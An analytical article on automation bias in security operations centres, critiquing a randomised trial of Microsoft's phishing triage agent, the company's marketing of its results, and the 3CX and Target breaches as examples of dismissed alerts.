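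Job experience is an imperfect guide in security as well. Bono found that analysts with no more than a year's experience had recall 8–9 percentage points higher than their more experienced colleagues, and suggests that juniors spend more of their working time on reported emails. This suggests that recent practice with a particular kind of alert may matter more than years in the profession, so a senior analyst who rarely handles phishing may need the assistant's help more than a junior who mostly handles phishing. The finding doesn't show that juniors resist wrong verdicts better, since recall also depends on how well they judge emails unaided.

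### A run of correct verdicts

People who trust an AI more are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason had 20 doctors diagnose 30 cases each and rate their trust in the AI after every case. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. But when trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. In all three of their preliminary studies, two of them with lay people, the rate at which participants switched to the AI's answer rose strongly with trust.

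These correlations combine changes in one person's trust with differences between people. Someone who reports high trust throughout may be more inclined to take advice in general. The other experiments can't separate the two, because neither had a group that started without correct answers. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct for every radiologist, and Chen and colleagues did the same with the first five labels in each condition. Their results may therefore describe people whose trust the researchers had deliberately built up.

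Analysts in a SOC can come to trust an assistant in the same way, without anyone intending it. In the example of 1,000 emails, 855 of the 865 benign verdicts are right, so an analyst who reads 20 benign verdicts a day would see a wrong one about every four days, and might not recognise it. The doctors learned the right diagnosis after every case, so their trust could fall when the AI misled them. An analyst who closes a real attack may never hear about it and will count that verdict as another success, so trust could keep rising even while the assistant makes mistakes.

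### Fluent reasons

A well-written explanation may make a wrong verdict more convincing. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a language model can argue persuasively even when it is wrong, and the tutoring experiment supports this. When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to the label, the error rate on wrongly labelled responses rose from 66% to 75% among tutors and from 76% to 80% among lay people. Across the conditions with AI help, written reasons produced a statistically significant increase in acceptance of wrong labels, but highlighting the relevant text did not.

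The reasons also led people to accept more of the correct labels, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Tutors took about 10 seconds per response with written reasons and 6 seconds with the label alone. They evidently spent some time on the reasons, but this didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group. One group saw only the answer, one saw the model's full reasoning, one saw a summary of that reasoning, one saw an argument for the answer, and one saw arguments on both sides.

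| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Full reasoning and one-sided arguments both clearly raised the acceptance of correct answers, but the reasoning left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and the one-sided argument raised it by just four points. The paper's figures therefore support only half of its main claim, that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, which gives every figure in the last column a margin of error of at least ten points either way, so the seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides could also be chance.

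The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, doesn't fit the headline either. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted 74 of every 100 correct answers and 58 of every 100 wrong ones, so their false trust was 58 in 132, or 44%. For people who saw only the answer it was 47%, the highest of any group. An explanation can lower false trust by persuading people to accept more correct answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones. For a SOC worried about missed attacks, the share of wrong answers that people accept is the more useful figure.

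Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to quality. When they rated the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged correctly only 56% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared explanation styles for alert triage. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were fastest with two or three sentences of prose, at 17 seconds per alert, but only 71% accurate. With a confidence bar and reasons available on request, they took 19 seconds and were 82% accurate. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that novices sometimes accepted the prose explanations uncritically. But the study didn't test anyone working unaided and gives no separate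 results for wrong recommendations, so it can't show how often the prose misled participants.

Participants in the tutoring and entrance-exam experiments had little to consult beyond the question and the AI's output, so their situation resembles that of an analyst who decides from the assistant's card alone. But an analyst can also look at the logs, and good reasons from the assistant can make that easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. If the assistant calls the invoice email benign because the sender's address belongs to a known supplier, the analyst can compare the address with the supplier's record in a few seconds. "The message shows no malicious intent" sounds equally assured but gives the analyst nothing specific to check. How much written reasons mislead analysts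 therefore probably depends on what the reasons contain and whether analysts check them.

### Loss of skill

Analysts who rely on an assistant for years might also become worse at judging alerts without it. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one analyst who compared that skill to reading a paper map, and who predicted that SOCs would end up with a generation of analysts who depend completely on language models. The analyst was not describing colleagues whose skills had already declined.

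Survey evidence is similarly indirect. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a poll by the vendor Swimlane of 500 security professionals and leaders at US or UK organisations that use AI. About a quarter (24%) said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 88% said it had improved their job satisfaction. Satisfaction was almost the same whether respondents thought AI helped or limited their skill development, so a team can't tell from job satisfaction whether its analysts are still learning.

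In the same poll, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Bono's trial, where analysts missed nearly half of the planted benign errors. The trial used only phishing emails and the poll asked about recommendations in general, but confidence alone doesn't show that people can catch errors.

Failing to acquire a skill is also different from losing one. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned the least. This is more relevant to trainees than to experienced analysts. In the example of 1,000 emails, a junior analyst who sees only the 135 with malicious verdicts would read 45 harmless messages instead of 900. They would have far less chance to learn what ordinary email in the organisation looks like, which they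 need to know when the assistant gets a verdict wrong.

To measure a decline in unaided skill, researchers would have to test analysts without the assistant before they adopted it and again months later, and compare them with similar analysts who never used it. Neither the interviews nor the poll did this. Researchers would also have to keep the original unaided score as the baseline, because otherwise a loss of skill would look like a drop in overreliance. If unaided analysts at first miss 17% of a set of attacks and analysts given a wrong benign verdict miss 46%, overreliance is 29 points. If unaided analysts later miss 30% and those given the wrong verdict still miss 46%, overreliance appears to fall to 16 points, even though the team catches no more attacks with the assistant and fewer without it.

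## A randomised trial that planted wrong verdicts

The best evidence on how security analysts respond to wrong verdicts comes from a single randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, reported in October 2025 by Bono, who works at the company. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft sorted reported emails, and the agent's verdict on some of them was deliberately wrong. An unaided group judged the same emails for comparison.

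### Emails, groups and pay

Bono began with 93 emails picked at random from those Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant wrong verdicts to study them.

To make a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to benign and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. Bono planted ten false negatives and five false positives, which were harmless emails with a malicious verdict. The paper gives the same procedure for both types, apparently by mistake. Presumably the false positives got explanations written for similar malicious emails. Bono also made sure that no detail in a reused explanation obviously contradicted the email.

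The agent's explanations are general enough to make such swaps easy. The paper reproduces one for a harmless newsletter. Its reasons are that the email shows no sign of phishing or malware, has a professional layout with an unsubscribe link, and makes no suspicious requests, and that an unknown sender is not enough to make an email malicious.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent was right about four malicious and 19 harmless ones, and wrong about one of each. Its precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

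Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The unaided group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aided group (56) saw the five emails with malicious verdicts first and then the 20 with benign verdicts. The verdict appeared on the main screen, and the explanation was in a text file.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same sorted order as the aided group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

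For each email, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the raw text of the message, a list of its links, pictures of what the links led to, and safe copies of any attachments. They had no sign-in logs. They had to choose between malicious and non-malicious, with no "unsure" button, and couldn't go back.

The aided group also learned from the instructions that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly (four in five and 19 in 20). Bono included these figures so that the results would depend less on what first-time users believed about the agent. Few working analysts have such figures, so they could trust an agent more or less than the trial's participants did.

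Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email they identified. Bono ranked them on accuracy and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles and paid them according to the result. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who took part in good faith $35.

This scheme made copying the agent attractive. Someone who accepted all 25 verdicts would have scored 35 of the 40 points in very little time. The published error rates imply averages of about 33 points in the aided group and 29 in the unaided group. Bono used safeguards to detect bad-faith answers and paid only $15 to anyone caught giving them, but an analyst who read quickly and mostly agreed with the agent would have done well. Analysts in a real SOC also work under time pressure, though few race their colleagues for a bonus.

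### Responses to right and wrong verdicts

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Aided | Unaided | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Benign, correct | Analyst called it benign | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
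| Benign, wrong (planted) | Analyst called it benign | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The last row shows the main result. About 26 of the 56 aided analysts missed the phishing email that the agent had called benign, compared with about nine of the 52 unaided analysts. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the verdict had no effect. The size of the effect is much less certain because each analyst saw only one such email, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 46 percentage points.

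The benign verdicts also helped. Unaided analysts called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for aided analysts. Across the 20 emails with a benign verdict, aided analysts averaged about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks than unaided analysts.

Wrong malicious verdicts made no significant difference to how often analysts made mistakes, and Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The result is consistent with that conclusion but also with a sizeable effect, since the margin of error runs from about 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 24 more. The five harmless emails that the agent wrongly called malicious were difficult anyway, as unaided analysts got nearly half of them wrong. The trial also doesn't firmly establish that wrong benign verdicts mislead analysts more than wrong malicious ones do, because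 the two effects differ by about 23 points, with a margin of error of about 25.

In the paper's discussion, Bono broadens the conclusion to claim that analysts do not "rubber stamp" the agent's verdicts in general. The fourth row of the table contradicts this for nearly a third of the analysts. Bono reports that row and uses it to argue for closing such emails automatically, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

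The order of the emails is a more serious problem for the central result. In the aided group, the planted false negative always came in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise harmless, while in the unaided group phishing emails could appear anywhere. After ten harmless emails in a row, people may expect the eleventh to be harmless too, whatever the agent's verdict. The blind group saw the same order as the aided group but without the verdicts, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the verdict. The paper lists this comparison among its measurements but reports these error rates only for the aided and unaided groups, so some of the 29 points could come from the order of the emails.

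Two other possible distortions look small. The aided group had fewer analysts with under a year's experience (20% against 31%). Such analysts had higher recall, but this would account for only about one point of the gap. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Four were from the unaided group, three from the aided group and six from the blind group, and it is unclear whether the 167 includes them. This filter affects the groups differently, because a careless analyst who copied the agent would score 92% and not be excluded. But even if all four people excluded from the unaided group had missed the planted attack, and all three from the aided group had caught it, the gap would still be about 20 points.

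Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Bono planted the false negatives on emails that the agent had classified correctly, and unaided analysts caught 83% of them. A real agent probably errs more often on emails that people also find hard; GPT-4's errors followed a similar pattern in Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment. If so, analysts would miss more of those emails with or without the agent, and the agent would cause a smaller share of the misses. Only ten emails had planted false negatives, all reported by one company's employees, so a few unusually convincing ones could have affected the result.

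### Discernment and the threshold for suspicion

The aided analysts might have missed more attacks because they became worse at telling phishing from harmless email, or because they wanted more evidence before calling an email malicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, can distinguish between these explanations.

The theory assumes that each email gives the analyst some level of suspicion. Phishing emails arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the analyst needs a threshold above which to call an email malicious. Two measures describe the analyst:

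- Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion that phishing arouses and the average that harmless email arouses, in standard deviations. At zero, the analyst can't tell them apart at all.
- The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative value means the analyst calls emails malicious readily, and a positive value means the analyst is reluctant to.

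Both follow from the share of phishing emails that analysts call malicious (H, for hits) and the share of harmless emails that they call malicious (F, for false alarms):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 84% becomes about 1. For the 20 emails that the agent called benign, the calculation is:

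| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing called malicious (H) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless email called malicious (F) | 35% | 14% |
| z(H) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| z(F) | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.28 | +0.49 |

The benign verdict mainly made analysts less ready to call an email malicious. Their sensitivity changed little, while their criterion moved from one side of neutral to the other. The aided analysts missed 46% of the planted attacks. They would have missed about 43% if only the criterion had moved and sensitivity had stayed at 1.34, compared with about 19% if only sensitivity had fallen.

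These figures use pooled rates, which combine all the analysts in a group. Researchers would normally calculate both measures for each person and then average them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, uses the same formula for d′ with a correction that adds half a hit to each count, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. With only one planted attack per analyst, that correction would give everyone a hit rate of either 25% or 75%, so individual scores would be almost uninformative. Pooling can also distort sensitivity when analysts have different thresholds. The 0.16 difference in sensitivity has a margin of error of at least 0.5 either way, so a real loss of discernment remains possible. The 0.77 shift in the criterion is too large to be explained by chance.

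*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where people decided whether two things matched. AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, but their overall accuracy was about the same as with another form of AI support.

The aided analysts' higher threshold was a reasonable response to what they knew. They had learned that 95% of benign verdicts were right, so the odds were 19 to 1 against an email with that verdict being phishing. Under the pay scheme, they lost four points for a missed phishing email and one for a false alarm. To earn the most points, an analyst should have called an email malicious only if its appearance was at least 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as likely for phishing as for harmless email. With the unaided group's sensitivity, that means a criterion of about 1.16, at which the analyst would miss about 69% of the planted attacks.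 The aided analysts' actual threshold was lower than this, so they were more suspicious of benign verdicts than would have earned them the most points.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a general model of advice-taking, in which accepting more advice raises the share of correct answers when the AI is more accurate than the person. (In that model, c measures the tendency to reject advice, so its values aren't comparable with those above.) But a SOC that loses far more than four times as much from a missed attack as from a false alarm would want its analysts to stay much more suspicious, even if that meant more mistakes overall.

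### What 6.5 times as many true positives means

The paper's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as analysts without it. This figure assumes auto-closing, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol, but no one in the trial worked that way. The aided analysts judged all 25 emails. To calculate the figure, Bono counted only their work on the emails the agent had flagged and used the agent's verdicts for the rest, while counting the unaided analysts' work on the entire queue.

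For each group, the measure is the expected number of phishing emails found, divided by the time spent:

unaided rate = share of emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst catches ÷ average time per email

aided rate = agent's precision × share of correct malicious verdicts the analyst confirms ⎯ divided by the average time per flagged email

At a base rate of about 12%, an unaided analyst spends most of the time on harmless messages, while an analyst with a perfect agent reads nothing but phishing. The advantage shrinks as the agent makes more mistakes or as phishing becomes more common:

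| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | True positives per minute, relative to unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The second row is the most realistic, although Bono calls the last row "pessimistic". An agent with 80% precision and recall is close to the one Microsoft measures internally, and 12% was the actual share in the random sample. A fivefold gain is still very large.

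Bono compares the aided group with the blind group and estimates that 78–87% of the gain comes from auto-closing and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. When analysts had to read every email, the agent saved them little time. They took 50.5 minutes to finish the queue, compared with 56.9 for the unaided group, and this 11% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.471).

The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Aided analysts spent an average of 2.8 on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. At those averages, the queue's five malicious and 20 harmless emails would take 50 minutes, which is almost exactly the total for the queue. Nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge an email in two seconds.

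Aided analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than unaided analysts did, which Bono interprets as analysts shifting their attention to the emails that matter. The sorting could explain this result too, because four of the aided group's five malicious emails came at the start, when people are still learning the task and probably work more slowly. The blind group's times would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

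### Accuracy and the missing attacks

The other headline figure is a 77% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The results below again assume auto-closing:

| | Unaided | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Much of the improvement with a perfect agent comes from the set-up. An analyst who sees only phishing emails can't mistake a legitimate email for phishing, so precision has to be 100%. F1 would have risen by about two-thirds even if the aided analysts had caught no more phishing than the unaided ones. The perfect agent would have scored 1.00 alone, and the analysts lowered that score by rejecting real phishing. The 80% agent would have scored 0.80 alone. It scored 0.77 with the analysts, who removed some false positives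 but also dismissed 12% of the phishing it had flagged.

With the 80% agent, F1 still rose by 48%, but recall fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The agent passes on 80% of the attacks and the analysts confirm 88% of those, so they catch about 70% of all attacks. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a fall of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). The paper then says the agent improved productivity without reducing protection.

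That doesn't follow, because a non-significant difference means only that chance could explain the fall, and a trial with samples this small would often miss a real one. The p-value implies a margin of error from about 15 points lower recall to about 8 points higher. It is also unclear why the adjustment shrinks the fall from 9 points to 4. The paper doesn't publish the full regression, and the one effect of experience it reports would account for only about one point of the five-point difference.

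A better test is Bono's own research question, which is whether recall stays within a narrow band of the unaided level, such as 3 percentage points either way. Both the adjusted fall of 4 points and the raw fall of 9 lie outside that band. Showing that recall stays inside it would take at least ten times as many analysts, because nearly the whole margin of error would have to fit within 3 points.

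Ndichu and colleagues report that automatic alert filters in working SOCs typically have to keep missed attacks below 2%. The agent in Bono's realistic scenario misses 20% of attacks before an analyst sees anything.

### The argument for closing benign emails automatically

Bono argues that showing analysts the emails the agent has called benign achieves little. The analysts mostly agree with the agent, including on many of its mistakes, and reading these emails takes time they could spend on likely attacks. The better the agent's recall, the fewer attacks those emails contain. Bono also suggests that some organisations may have hardly reviewed reported emails in the past because they found too few attacks to justify the effort, and that the agent could make the work worthwhile. For such an organisation, an unaided analyst who reads every email is too high a baseline.

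The first part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because aided analysts caught 54% of the planted false negatives and auto-closing would have caught none. If they read the whole queue, their recall would be about 81% rather than 70%. Reading the 20 emails takes 36 minutes, at 1.8 minutes each, and yields about half an extra attack, along with nearly three false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

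The argument also depends heavily on the agent's recall. If analysts go on confirming 88% of the phishing they see, the agent needs recall of about 90% for auto-closing to match the unaided group. An agent that dismissed 31–44% of attacks, as the model in Canale's simulations did, would leave the team catching only about 50–60% of them. But Bono tested the agent before its general release and expected it to improve, and a current version may already have recall above 80%. Customers would know only if Microsoft published recent recall figures.

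### From the paper to the marketing

Microsoft has used the trial widely in its marketing, and some of the claims have changed as they were repeated. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* advertised that analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster", with a footnote naming Bono's paper. This fairly describes the best case, since 6.5 times the rate is a 550% increase. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations* changed it to "6.5 times faster per minute".

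On the same day as Microsoft's post, Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, left out the time element and said the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts. Microsoft (2026) made the same claim about emails when it announced new features at the RSA security conference. Such an increase was impossible in this trial. Unaided analysts found 79% of the malicious emails, so nobody could have found more than about 1.3 times as many. Analysts with the 80% agent and auto-closing found fewer than unaided analysts did.

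The RSA announcement also claims "77% more accurate verdicts". That figure is the rise in F1 with a perfect agent, but most readers would take it to mean that far more verdicts were right. Unaided analysts judged about 68% of the emails correctly, so the share of correct verdicts could have risen by at most about half. It rose to about 83% when aided analysts read the whole queue.

The same announcement and Microsoft's *Security Copilot* page say triage was 78% faster. The paper reports no such speed result, but it does give 78% as the share of the productivity gain that comes from auto-closing in one scenario. It isn't clear whether the marketing figure comes from that number or from an unpublished calculation.

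The trial was not independent. Its author works for Microsoft, the agent is a Microsoft product and the emails came from Microsoft's employees, though the analysts came from outside the company. The announcement attributes these results to "independent randomized controlled studies", but a footnote on Microsoft's product page describes the trial as "a Microsoft internal study".

Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts, such as attempts to guess passwords across many accounts. Microsoft's documentation for the new version cites improvements in "controlled evaluations" of the phishing agent. Bono's trial tested only email, where most of the evidence fits in one folder. An alert about an unusual command on a server may require a search through logs, and the trial does not estimate how often the agent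 or an analyst would misjudge such an alert.

### The search for a second trial

No independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. The closest study is *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026). Participants in a simulated SOC judged a series of alerts with an AI tool whose recommendations were sometimes misleading. Some accepted its recommendations with less and less scrutiny. Others saw a misleading recommendation early and kept overriding the tool even after it became more accurate. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones.

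This suggests that the timing of an error may matter, which Bono's trial couldn't test because it planted only one error of each kind per person. But Malamas and Koutras don't report how many people took part or how often participants accepted wrong recommendations, and they describe no unaided group. Not all the participants were SOC analysts. The paper is also inconsistent about its design. They say all participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same recommendations, yet in the results they single out those who met a misleading recommendation early.

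*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) tested a chatbot that gave deliberately bad security advice, such as keeping passwords short and using memorable names. Some participants trusted and followed the advice, some rejected it, and some followed it despite distrusting it. The last group shows that people can rely on advice without trusting it, but the study excluded security professionals, who might have recognised the advice as bad at once.

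The studies by Pekaric and colleagues and by Rajhans, whose participants knew more about security, cannot show how often wrong advice misled them. In Rajhans's study, participants changed their first judgement on 12% to 23% of alerts after reading the AI's explanation, depending on the style of explanation.

A replication could fix the main weaknesses of Bono's trial without a much more complicated design. It would need to give each analyst several planted errors of each kind, drawn from a larger set of emails and including mistakes an agent really made. It would also need to publish the error rates of a group that saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts. Bono already has those data for the blind group, so Microsoft could answer the question about sorting without another trial.

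## What follows from a dismissed attack and from a false alarm

In Bono's trial, an analyst who closed a phishing email missed out on four points. In a working SOC, nobody would notice any immediate effect from closing it. The alert leaves the queue, and the attacker keeps whatever they obtained through the email. A false alarm is more visible because somebody has to investigate it and may interrupt legitimate work while doing so.

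### After a real attack is closed

Suppose the unpaid-invoice email also reached a second employee, who typed a password into the fake page. The assistant labels the message benign, and either the analyst agrees or the system closes the alert automatically. Nobody then looks for other recipients, removes the copies or resets the password. The attacker can sign in as the second employee, read their mail and send more fake invoices from a real company address.

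A few days later the SOC may get another chance to catch the attack, such as an alert about a sign-in from an unfamiliar country. Alongside an email marked as malicious, that sign-in would point to a stolen password, but because the team marked the email as benign, it looks more like a business trip. None of the experiments on triage tested how much an earlier closure changes later decisions, so the size of the effect is unknown. A closure can only matter later if an analyst checks the history, which the junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study did only about half the time.

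An assistant that compared every new alert with past ones would usually help, but it would also spread old mistakes. One head of security suggested to Thurner and colleagues that a language model could do this and recommend actions based on what the team did before. That would suit harmless events that recur, but if the team had wrongly closed the first alert, the model might recommend closing the next one too. None of the 25 practitioners reported using triage that drew on past alerts in this way. Wrong labels can still affect later verdicts in other ways. Microsoft's agent can save an analyst's correction as a lesson for similar messages, and CrowdStrike trained its model on analysts' labels.

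A suppression rule can do more damage than wrongly closing a single alert. A team that is tired of an alert can write a rule that stops the detection tool from raising it. If the alert came from a real attack, the rule hides every later alert that matches, including those from machines the attacker reaches later.

The label behind such a rule may be based on very little evidence. In the support thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff at 3CX, which makes phone software, marked an alert about their program as a "false positive" because they had received no updates and no similar reports. Nothing suggests that the alert reflected an attack, but anyone who later relied on the label would be treating a lack of information as evidence that the program was safe.

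Meanwhile, the SOC's figures look good because the team has closed the alert, probably quickly, and nothing in its records distinguishes this closure from a correct one. The team will learn of the mistake only if other evidence appears, perhaps through a call from a bank or the police.

The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that 51% of the infected computers found by live scans already had a "mitigated" label from endpoint detection software, which watches individual machines for attacks. Because this is a share of infected computers, the share of all "mitigated" computers that are still infected could be tiny if the software usually cleans up successfully. The label came from detection software rather than a triage verdict, but the finding shows that a tool's records can list an infection as dealt with when it is still there.

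### The 3CX compromise of 2023

3CX's phone software had more than 600,000 business customers and 12 million users, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. In March 2023, the company unknowingly sent customers versions of its desktop app that contained malicious code. CrowdStrike linked the attack to a North Korean state-sponsored group.

The endpoint security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. Its product recognised the app's behaviour as malicious, stopped the installers from running and quarantined them by default. Some customers found that their phone app had disappeared and complained on 3CX's forum. TechTarget reports that the moderators appeared to blame a SentinelOne error and told customers to raise it with SentinelOne.

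3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later told The Register that the company had not ignored the alerts. In the excerpt in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he says 3CX checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The scan found nothing wrong, so 3CX treated SentinelOne's alert as a false positive, which Galea called "not unusual" for internet phone apps. A second check a few days later gave the same result. On 29 March, CrowdStrike gave 3CX full details of the attack, and the company began urging customers to uninstall the app.

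The VirusTotal check was reasonable, but it was weak evidence against this alert. SentinelOne had detected what the app did, while 3CX checked whether antivirus products recognised the file. Clean results from many scanners can also look like independent confirmation when the scanners may all be missing the same new malware. Repeating the check a few days later added little for the same reason.

The malware also gave few further signs of an attack. Huntress, another security company, found that one component waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, gives a random delay of one to four weeks. An organisation that dismissed the first alert could therefore see nothing suspicious for a week and conclude that it had been right.

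Many organisations and outside security providers did overrule it. According to ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, they judged the warnings to be false positives and "whitelisted" the app, meaning they set their security tools to allow it. Where SentinelOne had been blocking the app, whitelisting it could remove the protection as well as the alert. A provider that whitelisted the app for all its customers would have exposed them all to the same mistake.

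Most customers probably suffered little harm. 3CX said the vast majority of systems had the files but were never infected, because the attackers chose which ones would receive the next stage. The company had an interest in saying so, but CrowdStrike also saw attackers operating machines directly in only a small number of cases. ReversingLabs cites evidence that cryptocurrency companies were the main target. The harm from the same wrong decision could therefore range from almost none to severe, depending on the customer.

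### The Target breach of 2013

Attackers entered the network of Target, a large US retailer, on 12 November 2013, using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, uses press reports and expert analyses to reconstruct what followed. By 30 November the attackers had put malware on most of Target's tills, where it copied card details as customers paid. That day they began installing programs on a server to move the stolen data out.

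Target's malware detection system, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed a version of their malware. They installed three versions on 30 November and two updates around midnight on 2 December. Symantec's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The attackers began moving stolen data out of the network on 2 December and continued for about two weeks. They took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

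The Star Tribune, citing Bloomberg, reports that Target's security team in Bangalore received the alerts on 30 November and notified the team at headquarters in Minneapolis. Target said in a statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Target Security Systems Detected Breach*, that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If both accounts are right, the first team escalated the alerts and the second set them aside, so careful triage at the first tier wasn't enough.

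Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. Investigators went back through the logs and found the FireEye alerts only after that, according to the Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*.

It is less clear why Target's team didn't follow up the alerts. The Senate staff say Target appears to have failed to respond, while the company says the team "acted upon" the activity but doesn't explain how. The Senate Commerce Committee conjectures that the team might have taken the alert, which had the generic name "malware.binary", for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. But FireEye had reportedly identified the servers the data would go to, so the team had something specific to investigate.

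Language models played no part in triage in the Target or 3CX case. As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have publicly blamed a breach on a language model's wrong triage verdict, although such a case could easily have escaped wide attention. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026), a November article about AI agents that close alerts, uses 3CX as its example.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Target's alerts became public only after outsiders discovered the attack and journalists looked into it. 3CX's customers complained about their alerts on a forum from the start, but an alert that a SOC closes internally leaves no public trace. To blame an assistant, a company would also need to find the closed alert, recover the verdict and work out whether it influenced the analyst, and it might then prefer not to publish the answer.

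### Time undetected and the cost of a breach

The two cases show why an attacker's total time undetected is a poor measure of the harm from one dismissed alert.

| | Target | 3CX |
|---|---|---|
| First known access | 12 November 2013 | Possibly November 2022 |
| First prominent alerts | 30 November 2013 | 22 March 2023 |
| Outsiders alerted the company to the attack | 12 December 2013 | 29 March 2023 |
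| From access to outside warning | 30 days | Four to five months |
| From alerts to outside warning | 12 days | 7 days |

Security companies usually measure time undetected, or "dwell time", from the attacker's entry. Dismissing an alert can only affect what happens afterwards, which at Target was 12 of the 30 days. The attackers began moving card data out about two days after the alert, so an analyst who reopened it a week later could have limited the theft but not prevented it.

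Average dwell time is also an imperfect guide to missed alerts because it includes attacks that raised no alert, such as four of the eleven that Yang and colleagues studied, and leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. A short average could mean that SOCs catch intruders quickly, or that more of the attacks they discover become obvious on their own, as ransomware does when the attacker demands payment.

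The average cost of a breach has a similar limitation because it covers only organisations that suffered a breach, and many dismissed attacks never become breaches. The Senate Commerce Committee uses Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", a model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, from research and delivery to stealing the data, and a defender can stop the attack at any step.

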